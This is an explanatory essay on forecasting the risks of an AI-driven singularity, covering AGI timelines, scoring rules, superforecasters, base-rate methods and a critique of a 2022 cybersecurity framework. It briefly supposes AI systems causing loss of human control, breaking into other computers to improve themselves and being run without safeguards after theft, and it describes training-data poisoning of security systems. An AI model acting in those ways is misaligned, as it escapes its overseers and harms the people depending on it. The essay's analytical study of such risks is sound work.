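# Forecasting the risks of an AI-driven technological singularity, and combining the forecasts into a risk framework

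## What is being forecast, and by whom

A technological singularity is a hypothesised period in which progress driven by artificial intelligence (AI) becomes so fast that nobody can foresee its results. The mechanism usually proposed is a loop in which AI systems design better AI systems, which then do the same. Researchers have tried to estimate the probabilities of the dangers using literature reviews, surveys of experts, forecasting tournaments, causal models and, since September 2026, panels of AI models.

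### The singularity hypothesis

The statistician I. J. Good gave the argument its standard form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine than people can. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention humanity need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He was hopeful about the machine, and his summary opens by claiming that human survival depends on building it early. He also forecast that an ultraintelligent machine would more probably than not exist before the twentieth century ended. None did, but "more probable than not" covers any probability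 from 51% to 99%, and the miss counts very little against a forecast of 51%.

The term "singularity" comes mainly from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, although a colleague recalled John von Neumann using it decades earlier for the accelerating pace of technology in general. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) tied it to greater-than-human intelligence, which Vinge thought might come from computers, large networks, close links between people and machines, or biology. Beyond that point, he wrote, "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He added, "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030." He accepted that it might never happen, for instance if hardware stopped improving because people could not automate the design work. If it did happen, he thought human extinction was possible, and perhaps not the most frightening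 outcome, given how humans treat animals.

### The events that forecasters ask about instead

Philosophers dispute whether the loop would run as Good supposed. Forecasters have a more practical problem, because they can score a forecast only if it specifies an event, a deadline and a way to settle afterwards whether the event happened. "The singularity" specifies none of these, so researchers ask about substitutes for it. And if Vinge was right that existing models fail beyond the singularity, forecasters also have little basis for predicting what would follow it.

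The most common substitute is the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do nearly all human intellectual work. Each study has to define what would count as AGI. Metaculus, a website that pools forecasts from the public, uses four conditions. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, reports that in February 2026 Metaculus forecasters gave AGI a 25% chance by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033, under a definition it calls "not great". In the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey run by the Forecasting Research Institute, AGI counts as having arrived once more than half of the panel's members agree that it exists. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the median expert's date under that definition as 2050. The 17-year gap between 2033 and 2050 presumably reflects differences in both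 the forecasters and the questions they were asked.

Other questions concern the speed of progress, which is closer to what Good and Vinge had in mind. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) described "slow", "moderate" and "rapid" scenarios for 2030 and asked experts which one the panel's members would then say had come about. They first reported the average expert's answer for "rapid" as a 23% chance. But the experts were predicting what the panel would say, not giving the probability of rapid progress, so the 23% is a poor guide to how likely they think rapid progress is. The Forecasting Research Institute revised the report after readers pointed out the error.

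Researchers forecasting harm, rather than AGI or rapid progress, usually ask about a global catastrophe, an event that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. They also have to separate catastrophes caused by AI from all the others. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* explains that LEAP asks about catastrophes from any source and about those caused by AI. In May and June 2026, LEAP's experts gave a 4.2% chance of a catastrophe from any source by 2050, and 2% for one caused by AI. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports these figures and introduces the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a dashboard of forecasts made by AI models.

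Extinction is a much narrower event than catastrophe. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), held in 2022, defined it as a fall of the human population below 5,000. A disaster could kill four billion people, half of humanity, and still leave the population far above that threshold. Quoting a probability of catastrophe as a probability of extinction may therefore overstate the forecast many times over.

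Loss of human control is harder to classify, because it need not kill anyone. In September 2026 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano said he saw "meaningful risk" of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). Although the headline mentions extinction, the loss of control Christiano described might lead to extinction or might leave billions of people alive with no say over what happens next. AIRO has a separate question on human "disempowerment" for this reason. It also has questions on smaller harms, with thresholds such as 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damages.

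These events overlap but are not the same. AGI could arrive without doing great harm. AI well short of AGI could cause a catastrophe if it helped someone build a weapon. Extinction would also count as a global catastrophe, unless the decline were too slow to kill a tenth of humanity within any five years. A singularity in Vinge's sense could come with any of these harms or none.

### Probabilities and how to score them

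Forecasters answer such questions with numbers because readers can take words to mean something the writer didn't intend. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) recounts how, in 1961, the US joint chiefs of staff put the chance that the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba would succeed at roughly 30%. Their report to President Kennedy called this "a fair chance". The report's author meant "not too good", but Kennedy allegedly thought it meant something better.

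A probability runs from 0 (the event will not happen) to 1 (it certainly will), or 0% to 100%. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so a probability of 20% gives odds of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, or one to four. Odds are almost equal to the probability for rare events (1% gives odds of about 0.0101) but much larger for likely ones (99% gives odds of 99).

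Forecasters can estimate the probability of some events from base rates, meaning how often the events have happened in comparable past cases. Mellers and colleagues, for example, give the yearly risk of dying in a flood in the United States as 1 in 8 million. War with North Korea and an intelligence explosion have no such record. A probability for either one expresses how strongly a person believes it will happen, given the available evidence, and people with the same evidence can disagree.

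Studies often summarise that disagreement by the median, the middle answer when all the answers are put in order. If five people put the chance of some disaster at 0.1%, 1%, 2%, 10% and 50%, the median is 2% but the mean is 12.6%, mostly because of the 50% answer. Forecasts of AI catastrophe can differ by factors of a hundred or more, so the choice between median and mean can affect the result more than anything else in the analysis.

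Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of a hundred events a 20% chance, around twenty of them happen. Calibration can't be judged from a single event. Someone who always gives the long-run average may be perfectly calibrated, but their forecasts don't help anyone tell which events are more likely. A good forecaster also gives higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't.

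The Brier score measures both qualities together. It takes the gap between forecast and reality for each possible outcome, counting what happened as 1 and what did not as 0, squares the gaps and adds them. Zero is perfect and 2 is the worst possible. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, give the example of a forecaster who says that an event is 90% likely:

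If it happens: (0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.02  
If it does not: (0.9 − 0)² + (0.1 − 1)² = 1.62

Answering 50% to every yes-or-no question earns 0.5 whatever happens, which makes a handy mark for ignorance.

Under this rule, forecasters also always get their best expected score by stating their true belief, and statisticians call a rule with this property "strictly proper". A forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely, and says so, expects a score of 0.7 × 0.18 + 0.3 × 0.98 = 0.42. If the same person says 100%, the expected score is 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 2 = 0.6, which is worse.

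Scoring forecasts against outcomes works poorly for very rare events. If one forecaster gives a catastrophe a 1% chance, another gives it 0.1%, and it does not happen, their scores differ by only about 0.0002, even though the first thought it ten times as likely.

### Superforecasters

A superforecaster is a person with a measured record of unusually accurate probability forecasts. The category came out of American intelligence work. In 1988, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked professionals for the probabilities of political events up to five years ahead, such as a peaceful end to apartheid or the removal of Gorbachev in a coup. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) recounts that the experts often struggled to beat simple statistical models or even chance. A later report from the National Academy of Sciences urged the intelligence agencies to track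 the accuracy of their analysts' forecasts. The agencies' research arm, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), responded with a competition.

The Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE) tournament ran from 2011 to 2015 with five university-based teams. The Good Judgment Project, whose members included Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers, won every year. It recruited thousands of volunteers through professional societies, alumni associations and science blogs, and they put probabilities on more than 500 events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 1 January 2012 and who would be inaugurated as president of Russia in 2012.

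After the first year, the project put the 60 most accurate forecasters, about the top 2%, into five teams of twelve. This tested whether their accuracy came from luck or skill, because lucky forecasters should fall back towards the average in the second year. The 60 did not, and they beat every other group by a wide margin. Working together probably helped them, since the project's experiments had already shown that teams outperform people working alone. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions*, a later paper on the same people, accordingly calls them "partly discovered and partly created".

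The term "superforecaster" now has a fairly exact meaning. Murphy and colleagues use it for people who finished in the top 2% in some year of the ACE tournament, plus a smaller number whom the company Good Judgment Inc. picked for their accuracy on its public forecasting site. Radanliev, De Roure and colleagues (2022), in *Super-forecasting the ‘technological singularity’ risks from artificial intelligence*, use "super-forecasting" differently, for predictions they made themselves from a review of literature and data sources.

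The record covers short-term politics and economics. In the first two years of the tournament, the 199 questions stayed open for 102 days on average, and the longest for 418. Even within those spans, forecasts were much more accurate when the answer was near. On questions open for at least a month, Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters' average Brier score was 0.25 for forecasts made in the first week and 0.07 for those made in the last. Untrained people working alone scored 0.46 and 0.26, so superforecasters at the start of a question did about as well as untrained people at the end.

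A forecast made in 2026 about 2050 looks ahead about twenty times as far as the longest questions in the tournaments of the 2010s. The XPT compared superforecasters with specialists in existential risks. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the results, describes the superforecasters' accuracy as proven "over short time horizons". Their habits of mind may carry over to longer horizons, but the tournaments of the 2010s could not show that they do.

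### From probability to risk

To compare dangers, "risk" has to mean probability together with the size of the harm, though people sometimes use it to mean probability alone. Multiplying probability by deaths, a 10% chance of an accident that kills a million people has an expected toll of 100,000, while a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe that kills 800 million has an expected toll of 800,000. The catastrophe is a hundred times less likely, but its expected toll is eight times higher. This calculation leaves out some differences between harms, such as whether society can recover from them.

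An analyst has to do two jobs to get from the forecasts to such an account. One is to combine many people's forecasts of the same event. IARPA's *Aggregative Contingent Estimation* page lists this among the programme's aims, to "elicit, weight, and combine" many analysts' judgments. The rule for combining them can change the answer a good deal. For example, the five invented forecasts above had a median of 2% and a mean of 12.6%.

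The other job is to combine forecasts of different events, which can overlap. Adding LEAP's 2% for an AI catastrophe to its 4.2% for a catastrophe from any source would count the AI risk twice, because the larger figure already includes it. Even subtracting them, to get 2.2% for everything other than AI, is only approximate, because the median expert on one question may not be the median expert on the other. When one event makes another more likely, the analyst needs conditional forecasts, which give the probability of an event if some other stated thing happens. Suppose that AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2050, and that the chance of an AI catastrophe by then is 4% if it arrives and 0.2% if it does not. The overall chance is 0.5 × 4% + 0.5 × 0.2% = 2.1%. Nearly all of that comes from the 4% estimate, which has the least evidence behind it.

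## A framework built from a literature review: the 2022 cybersecurity study

In June 2022, Radanliev and colleagues, four researchers at the universities of Oxford, Warwick and Keele, published a computer security paper in *Evolving Systems* that tried to turn forecasts of singularity risk into a framework. They compared search trends, reviewed literature, surveyed data sources, made fourteen forecasts of their own and then proposed algorithms to protect computer systems from "rogue AI". Although they use the term "super-forecasting", their main text describes no panel of forecasters with measured records.

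### Search trends, literature and data

The study begins with Google Trends, which shows how often people search for a term, scaled so that the highest point on the chart is 100. In February 2021, worldwide interest stood at 73 for cybersecurity, 61 for AI and 3 for cyber risk. The study concludes that the world cares more about securing computers than about the risks of connecting them. That is a lot to infer from one search term, because "cyber risk" is a specialist's phrase and a worried member of the public might well search for "ransomware" instead. The study does not base any of its forecasts on these figures.

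The researchers searched Web of Science, Scopus and Google Scholar in two passes. They picked prominent papers by citations and relevance, and recent ones by date and the standing of the journal, because new papers have had little time to gather citations. Their summary table covers five papers, all qualitative reviews or surveys, and they conclude that such reviews dominate the field. The main text does not give the search terms, the number of papers found or the reasons for choosing these five, so nobody could repeat the review to check that conclusion. They also wrongly claim that every AI algorithm now in use derives from one algorithm developed 34 years earlier, citing the 1986 paper on backpropagation, a way of training neural networks. Decision trees and naive Bayes classifiers, which they list among the tools for detecting intruders, do not use backpropagation.

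The survey of data sources deals with a real obstacle. Analysts lack the data to put probabilities on cyberattacks, and the authors blame this mainly on organisations having no strategy for collecting them. They list sources that could help in combination:

- search engines such as Shodan, which find devices exposed to the internet
- dark-web markets for illicit goods
- repositories of malware
- an organisation's own records, such as reports from software that scans for vulnerabilities

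An insurer with several years of such records might work out a base rate, meaning how often a given kind of attack succeeds. The study's main text includes only the list and takes no frequencies from these sources, so the forecasts seem to rest on the authors' own judgement of what they had read.

The authors describe their whole method as "red teaming". *Design of a dynamic and self adapting system, supported with artificial intelligence* (Radanliev and De Roure, 2020) had used the term to mean challenging plans, policies, systems and assumptions as an adversary would. In security work, a red team often attacks a real system and reports what broke. The main text of the 2022 study records no such exercise, and the authors probably mean that they thought through what an attacker would do.

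### The fourteen forecasts

Six forecasts concern how AI will improve the assessment of cyber risk. Three start from the move to home working during the Covid-19 pandemic. In one, organisations use AI to recognise patterns of attack and automate their defences against phishing and ransomware, which frees scarce security experts for hands-on work. In others, AI manages employees' devices remotely, picks out malicious bots and helps run IT systems that have become too complex for people. Several of these forecasts would suit a report on the IT industry, and none involves AI that improves itself without limit.

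Four more describe how attackers will use AI. One is data poisoning, in which an attacker slips misleading examples into a defensive system's training data so that the system later misses real attacks. The authors also expect attackers to study how automated defences make decisions, to steal or copy the data that defenders train on, and to set off false alarms that disguise a real attack. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) had already predicted "early and enthusiastic deployment" of AI in cybersecurity for both attack and defence.

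The remaining four are the most useful because they explain why defences will fail. Academic researchers, for example, train specialised systems on old datasets. These systems perform well in the laboratory but fail in use because the threats have changed since the data was collected. Companies have plenty of fresh data but use old algorithms. The authors add that privacy law restrains defenders but not attackers, that criminals sell each other their tools while defenders' tools stay isolated, and that small firms cannot afford AI defences. An analyst could check some of this, for instance by comparing losses from AI-driven attacks at small and large firms.

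The main text gives no probability for any of the fourteen. At most, it uses phrases such as "will likely lose", its prediction for defensive algorithms if nobody finds alternatives to the present data very soon. Readers can interpret "likely" in many ways, just as Kennedy could interpret "a fair chance" in many ways.

The timing of the forecasts is also vague. In a manuscript version, apparently an earlier draft, Radanliev and colleagues wrote that AI for IT operations would rise "in 2021", and they gave the same year for two other forecasts. The journal version has "from 2021" in all three places. The change is understandable, since 2021 was over by the time the article appeared, but it removed the only deadlines the forecasts had. Without a deadline, there is no date at which they can be judged wrong, because the predicted change could still come later.

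Without numbers, readers also cannot tell what the forecasts imply together. The study predicts under its first heading that cybersecurity will "emerge stronger" from the pandemic, and under its last that attackers will gain the upper hand in several ways. Both could be true if defences improve but attacks improve faster, but the main text does not estimate whether successful attacks will become more or less common.

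### Algorithms for systems under attack

The framework starts from a sound principle. Since nobody can secure every system, Radanliev and colleagues want systems that keep operating after an attacker has compromised part of them. This can greatly reduce a risk. Suppose a hospital has a 20% chance each year of an attack that shuts it down for ten days. Its expected loss is 0.2 × 10 = 2 days a year. Stronger defences that halved the chance of such an attack would reduce the loss to 1 day. A backup system that cut the shutdown to two days would reduce it to 0.4 days, even though attacks would succeed as often as before. The principle is less useful against extinction, because nobody recovers from it.

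The authors also want defences whose decisions people can explain. Deep learning can find hidden patterns in data, so it may catch a "zero-day" attack, which exploits a flaw the defenders do not yet know about. But if experts cannot explain why the system raised an alarm, they have less reason to trust it, and other organisations will find it harder to reuse.

The paper details the framework twice, as seven algorithms (A1 to A7) in the text and as six "solutions" (A1 to A6) in a table.

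| Label | Algorithm in the text | Solution in the authors' table |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Use public information to predict and prevent automated attacks | Use new forms of data to build more efficient algorithms, and test their efficiency and power consumption |
| A2 | Recognise polluted training data | Benchmark unexpected risks from hostile AI, and build AI that needs less memory |
| A3 | Map how hostile AI could profile a target, and help to detect attacks at the edge of the network | Forecast the likeliest path to more efficient algorithms |
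| A4 | Obstruct attackers' reconnaissance | Check the security of AI systems, and design ones that adapt when compromised |
| A5 | Learn how attackers process public data on a large scale | Predict cyber risks in real time |
| A6 | Detect hostile bots cheaply | Prevent bias, and forecast catastrophic and existential events |
| A7 | Group and classify data with newer software | None |

The text and the table use the same labels, but their contents are hard to match. A2, for instance, is a detector of poisoned data in the text and a programme of benchmarking and memory-saving in the table. The study presents the table as corresponding to its forecasts, but does not show which of the fourteen forecasts led to which solution. Little of the design follows from the principle of surviving an attack. Only the fourth solution deals directly with compromised systems, while most of the algorithms predict,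 detect or prevent attacks.

The sixth solution is the most relevant to the singularity. It includes forecasting the risk and effects of catastrophic events, such as an AI cyberattack combined with a global war. The framework therefore leaves this forecasting for later work.

The authors propose to teach A4 to write its own improved algorithms, which is odd in a framework meant to guard against runaway AI. They probably mean something modest, since the tool they name is a programming language for algebra on large datasets. Even so, this is a small version of the loop that Good described, and the main text includes no limit on what the algorithm may change.

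To validate the framework, the authors compare it with existing ones. They report that it complies with Morpheus, NVIDIA's software framework for using AI to filter and classify large volumes of security data, and with a report on AI and cybersecurity by a task force of the think tank CEPS. They also cite advice from ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, that organisations should make sure AI is secure before using it for protection. They conclude from this agreement that the framework is valid.

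Agreement of this kind shows that the proposals fit current practice, but not that they work, because a design can follow every recommendation and still fail under attack. Radanliev and colleagues state that they developed no code, so there was no working system to test. A test could run the same attacks on two copies of a network, one with the new algorithms and one without, and measure how much of each kept running. Even a good result would not confirm the forecasts, because a strong defence against data poisoning does not show how often attackers will try it.

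### From cyberattack to singularity

The 2022 study says that continued use of AI in defence and security "could eventually lead to" a singularity, but it does not set out the steps. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a singularity as requiring AI that can develop systems more intelligent than people. A program could poison training data or run a phishing campaign without that ability. It could still do terrible damage, perhaps by shutting down a power grid in winter, without setting off runaway progress.

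The main text of the study doesn't trace the steps by which an AI disaster could happen. Someone could add such a chain, for example one in which attackers steal an advanced AI model and run it without its safeguards, or one in which an AI system breaks into other computers and uses them to improve itself. Each route would need several things to go wrong in turn, and a forecaster would have to estimate every step. The authors cite an existing AI project, SingularityNET, as a sign that the singularity may not be distant. They say it resembles some of their forecasts but do not explain how.

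They also treat the singularity as inevitable and cite Good for this. But Good thought an intelligence explosion was certain only if somebody built an ultraintelligent machine, which he did not treat as certain. The assumption also conflicts with the study's own objective, which is to "mitigate the probability" of a singularity without preventing it, because an inevitable event has a probability of 1 and no framework can lower that. Perhaps the authors mean that they want to delay the singularity or reduce the harm it does. Either aim makes sense, but the first requires a forecast of dates and the second a forecast of damage.

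The study closes by proposing that, once artificial superintelligences exist, humanity could form a coalition with the like-minded ones. It reasons that superintelligences may disagree with one another, as intelligent people do. For the coalition to work, at least one of them would have to share human aims and keep sharing them after it no longer needed human help. The study also quotes the futurist Ray Kurzweil's view that people today can hardly predict life after a singularity, which makes it hard to rely on a prediction about whom the superintelligences would side with.

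### Making the forecasts scorable

Related work from 2022 includes more measurement. Radanliev, De Roure and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasts on Future Evolution of Artificial Intelligence and Intelligent Systems*, analysed research records on AI by year, country, language and organisation. These counts show who has been publishing, but they don't estimate the probability of a future event. A follow-up on hospitals and other health services, *Advancing the cybersecurity of the healthcare system*, comes closer to doing so. It proposes testing a forecasting algorithm on the rise in cyber risk during the pandemic, by measuring the frequency and severity of attacks and then applying confidence intervals and time-bound ranges. Anyone could check forecasts in that form against what later happened.

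The original study's fourteen forecasts would need similar treatment. Data poisoning, for example, could become the question "By the end of 2028, will ENISA have reported at least ten cases in which attackers corrupted the training data of a security product in use?" This question has a specific event, a deadline and a source to settle it. A forecaster who answered 30% would get a Brier score of 0.98 if the answer was yes and 0.18 if it was no. Several people could answer independently, and an analyst could pool their probabilities by a rule chosen in advance.

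Combining the forecasts would require information about how the predicted events overlap. Stealing training data, poisoning a defensive system and disguising an attack could be three separate incidents or three stages of one. If each has a 10% chance in a given year, the chance that at least one happens is 10% when all three always happen together and 30% when no two ever do. The framework would also need an estimate of the harm from each kind of attack, with and without the proposed algorithms.

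*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) treats a coherent scenario as necessary for reliable numbers, and the 2022 study's explanations of why defences fail could help in building several such scenarios. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) goes further by first modelling the risk without AI, as a baseline, and then estimating how much AI adds. This is possible for cyberattacks because people carried them out long before they had AI to help, but a singularity has no earlier record to use as a baseline.

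## Estimating an event that has never happened

No singularity has ever happened, so forecasters have to take a base rate from a reference class, which is a set of past events that seem similar. Nobody can prove that one class is the right one, and the choice can change the starting estimate by a factor of thousands.

### Four comparisons

One comparison is with ambitious technologies that people set out to build. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) lists eleven advances that scientists and engineers pursued and achieved, in a median time of 75 years. At a steady rate, that means about a 9% chance of success in any ten years. This figure is too high for ambitious projects in general, because the list leaves out projects that never succeeded.

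A singularity could also be the latest in a series of growth accelerations. The world economy has sped up sharply about twice in two million years, first with farming and then with industry. That rate implies a 0.001% chance of another acceleration in any ten-year period.

The risk of human extinction can be compared with that of other species. If a typical mammal species lasts about a million years, its chance of dying out in any given decade is also 0.001%. However, no other mammal has built machines that might replace it.

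Sceptics may prefer to estimate the risk by counting failed predictions of doom. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, David Thorstad (2024) describes a model from 1960 in which the human population became infinite by 2026. The actual population is a little over eight billion. Someone who knew of a hundred such predictions, all of them wrong, might give the next one a chance of about 1%.

These numbers differ partly because they concern different events, from the arrival of AGI to extinction. But the problem remains even for a single event. AGI, for example, would be a new technology and a possible cause of faster growth, and at least one prediction of it, Good's, has already failed.

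### Laplace's rule

Another approach uses only the fact that the event has not happened yet. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all they know is that it has risen every day so far. Applying his answer to AGI requires assuming that every year has the same unknown chance p of success, and that before the first attempt all values of p from 0 to 1 are equally likely.

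For a given p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Averaging over all values of p gives:

∫₀¹ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/(n + 1)

In the same way, the chance of n + m failures in a row is 1/(n + m + 1). Dividing this by 1/(n + 1) gives the chance that m more failures follow the first n, which is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). The chance of at least one success in the next m years is therefore:

1 − (n + 1)/(n + m + 1) = m/(n + m + 1)

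Historians usually date AI research from a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. That makes 70 years of failure by 2026, so the chance of AGI in the following ten years is 10/(70 + 10 + 1) = 10/81, or about 12%. But one could argue that people have been trying to automate their work for as long as they have farmed. Counting from 10,000 BC gives about 12,025 failures and a chance of 10/12,036, or about 0.08%. The two estimates differ by a factor of about 150, and neither uses any information about AI except that AGI has not yet been built.

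The length of a trial matters much less after so many failures. Counting in months since 1956 gives a ten-year chance of AGI of 120/(840 + 120 + 1), or 12.5%. Trial length matters more at the start of a run. Davidson points out that in 1956 the rule, with yearly trials, would have given a 50% chance of AGI within one year and a 91% chance within ten. With monthly trials, the ten-year figure would have been 99%. All three of these 1956 figures are implausibly high, given how long ambitious research usually takes.

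### Semi-informative priors

Davidson's remedy is to build that knowledge into his prior, the probability he holds before looking at a particular piece of evidence. He calls this prior "semi-informative" because he chooses it using common sense and reference classes but ignores the details of how AI works.

He replaces Laplace's 50% with a lower "first-trial probability", the chance of success in the first year of trying. If this is 1/N, then in the version he mostly uses, the chance of success in the next m years after n failures is:

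m/(N + n + m − 1)

With N = 2, this is Laplace's rule. With N = 300, it has the same effect as adding 298 imaginary years of failure before the count begins, and it implies an even chance of success within the first 299 years. Applied to the ten years from 2026, the formula gives these chances of AGI:

| First-trial probability | Counting from 1956 | Counting from 10,000 BC |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 12% | 0.083% |
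| 1/100 | 5.6% | 0.082% |
| 1/300 | 2.6% | 0.081% |
| 1/1,000 | 0.9% | 0.077% |

A low first-trial probability makes the start date matter less, because someone who expected a wait of centuries learns little from 70 years of failure. But twelve thousand years of failure would still outweigh every other input. Davidson thinks ancient years should count for less, since technology advanced far more slowly then. Weighted by population, economic growth or technological progress, the period from 5000 BC to 1956 counts for only 139 to 220 modern years. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, he puts the chance of AGI by 2036, as of the end of 2020, at 4.2% if he counts from 1956. Starting in 5000 BC lowers that to 0.22% if all years count equally, but only to about 3% if he weights them.

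That leaves the first-trial probability itself, which affects the result most. Davidson uses four reference classes to choose it:

- The record of ambitious research fields suggests something between 1/300 and 1/50.
- The rarity of technologies that transform society suggests less than 1/130.
- Famous mathematical conjectures have had a chance of about 1/170 of being solved in a given year.
- Scientists in 2020 were pursuing perhaps ten transformative technologies, and a value above 1/100 would imply that they would achieve implausibly many of them within a decade.

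He settles on a range of 1/1,000 to 1/100, calls all of these arguments fairly weak, and says a reasonable person's numbers could differ from his by a factor of three or more.

Years may also be the wrong thing to count, because the number of AI researchers and the computing power they use have grown so fast. Davidson's central estimate for 2036 rises from 4% to 8% when he counts growth in research effort instead, and to 15% when he counts growth in computing power. He averages the approaches using weights he set by intuition, including 10% on AGI being impossible, and gets 8%, with a range from 1% to 18%.

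A reader of *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, an explanation of the method, objected that it makes no sense to speak of a "first trial" for AGI. Davidson answers this kind of criticism by saying that the trials are a convenient way to spread probability over time, and that other reasonable ways give similar results. A more serious limitation is that the method excludes evidence about how close researchers are to AGI. It counts the years since 2021 only as more failures, however much AI systems improved during them. Davidson intended his 8% as a starting point for people to revise using such evidence, and a great deal of it was available by 2026.

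### Growth modes

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson looked for a pattern in past accelerations of economic growth. He combined estimates of world population and output going back two million years and fitted them with a series of "growth modes", periods in which the economy doubled at a steady rate. In his preferred model, the doubling time was about 224,000 years for hunting, 909 years for farming and 6.3 years for industry. Farming and industry each grew more than a hundred times faster than the mode before. If the next jump is of similar size, the world economy will double every one to three weeks.

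Hanson called this "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate". Much of the precision comes from the choice of model. He also tried a simpler model, a sum of four exponential curves, which fitted the data almost as well, with an average error of 1.8% instead of 1.7%. In that model, the next doubling time could be anything from about 18 days to four years.

The timing is even less certain. Hanson assumed that the economy doubles a similar number of times in each mode. His preferred model then put the next transition in 1976 or 1996, and both dates had passed by the time he revised the paper in 2000. The simpler model gave 1963, 2032 or 2066, depending on which earlier mode he used for comparison.

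Hanson's choice to count doublings of the economy instead of years also changes the base rate. Two accelerations in two million years gave a chance of 0.001% per decade. On Hanson's figures, those two million years contain only about 26 doublings. If the economy now doubles every 15 years, a decade contains two-thirds of a doubling, and two accelerations in 26 doublings imply a chance of about 5% per decade, roughly 5,000 times the estimate from counting years.

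The growth curve also can't show what would cause the next jump. In *Economics Of The Singularity*, a 2008 article in IEEE Spectrum, Hanson proposed machine intelligence at or above the human level as the cause. Econlib (2008), an economics site, quotes the article's forecast that growth would speed up by a factor of 60 to 250, so that an economy now doubling in 15 years would double in a week to a month. Dividing 15 years by those factors gives three weeks to three months. Hanson may instead have used the 6.3-year doubling time from his preferred model, which fits the shorter range.

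The argument can support only a weak conclusion, because there are so few jumps in growth to learn from and prehistoric output is estimated from a handful of guesses about population. In a comment on *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, a researcher who had modelled the same history wrote that the data were so bad that sophisticated mathematics might offer no more insight than informal debate. A modest version of the argument survives this criticism. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* argues that growth has increased greatly over history for reasons economists do not fully understand, and that 120 years of steady growth are too few to rule out another increase.

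### Survivors' records

Counting past events can also underestimate the risk of extinction, because nobody survives to record their own. If 1,024 inhabited planets each had a 50% chance of destruction every century, about one would be left after ten centuries. Its inhabitants would have seen ten safe centuries, so Laplace's rule would give them a 1/12 chance (about 8%) of destruction in the next, when the true chance is still 50%.

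In *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) call the gap that this leaves in the historical record an "anthropic shadow". This gap affects estimates of extinction much more than estimates of AGI, since people would probably have lived to notice AGI unless it had killed them at once. It also weakens the comparison with failed predictions of doom, because any prediction of total extinction that people can look back on must have failed, however dangerous the world was.

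Near misses can help researchers estimate the probability of an event that has never happened. If asteroids of a certain size have a 0.4% chance of hitting the Earth each year, a century of records will contain no impact about two times in three, and in those cases a researcher who counts only impacts will underestimate the danger. Counting the asteroids that narrowly missed gives a better estimate. Smaller disasters can help in the same way if their causes resemble those of larger ones.

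### The chance that the argument is wrong

Physicists overlooked this selection effect when they assessed the safety of a particle accelerator at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York. They argued that its collisions could not destroy the Earth, partly because cosmic rays have caused similar collisions throughout history and the Moon and stars are still there. But observers would see a surviving planet and stars even if such collisions were dangerous and the observers had been lucky. The accelerator had been running for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed the omission. Their corrected estimate of the risk was still extremely low.

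Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, use this case to make a general argument about very small probabilities. When experts calculate the chance of a catastrophe, they are really giving its probability on the assumption that their argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A is the soundness of the argument, the full probability is:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

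The vertical bar means "given that". Suppose a report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report contains a serious mistake and, if it does, a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe. The chance of catastrophe is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

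The chance of a serious error may be higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in a thousand and one in a hundred papers would be retracted if all journals faced the scrutiny that the top ones do, and many flawed papers escape retraction. Longer arguments are more likely to contain an error. The Brookhaven analysis took about 30 steps to reach a bound of two in a billion per year. If each step had a one-in-ten-thousand chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the bound. The problem is worse when the claimed probability is even smaller. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist at CERN spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that its Large Hadron Collider would cause a black-hole disaster, which implies far more certainty than anyone can have in an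 argument.

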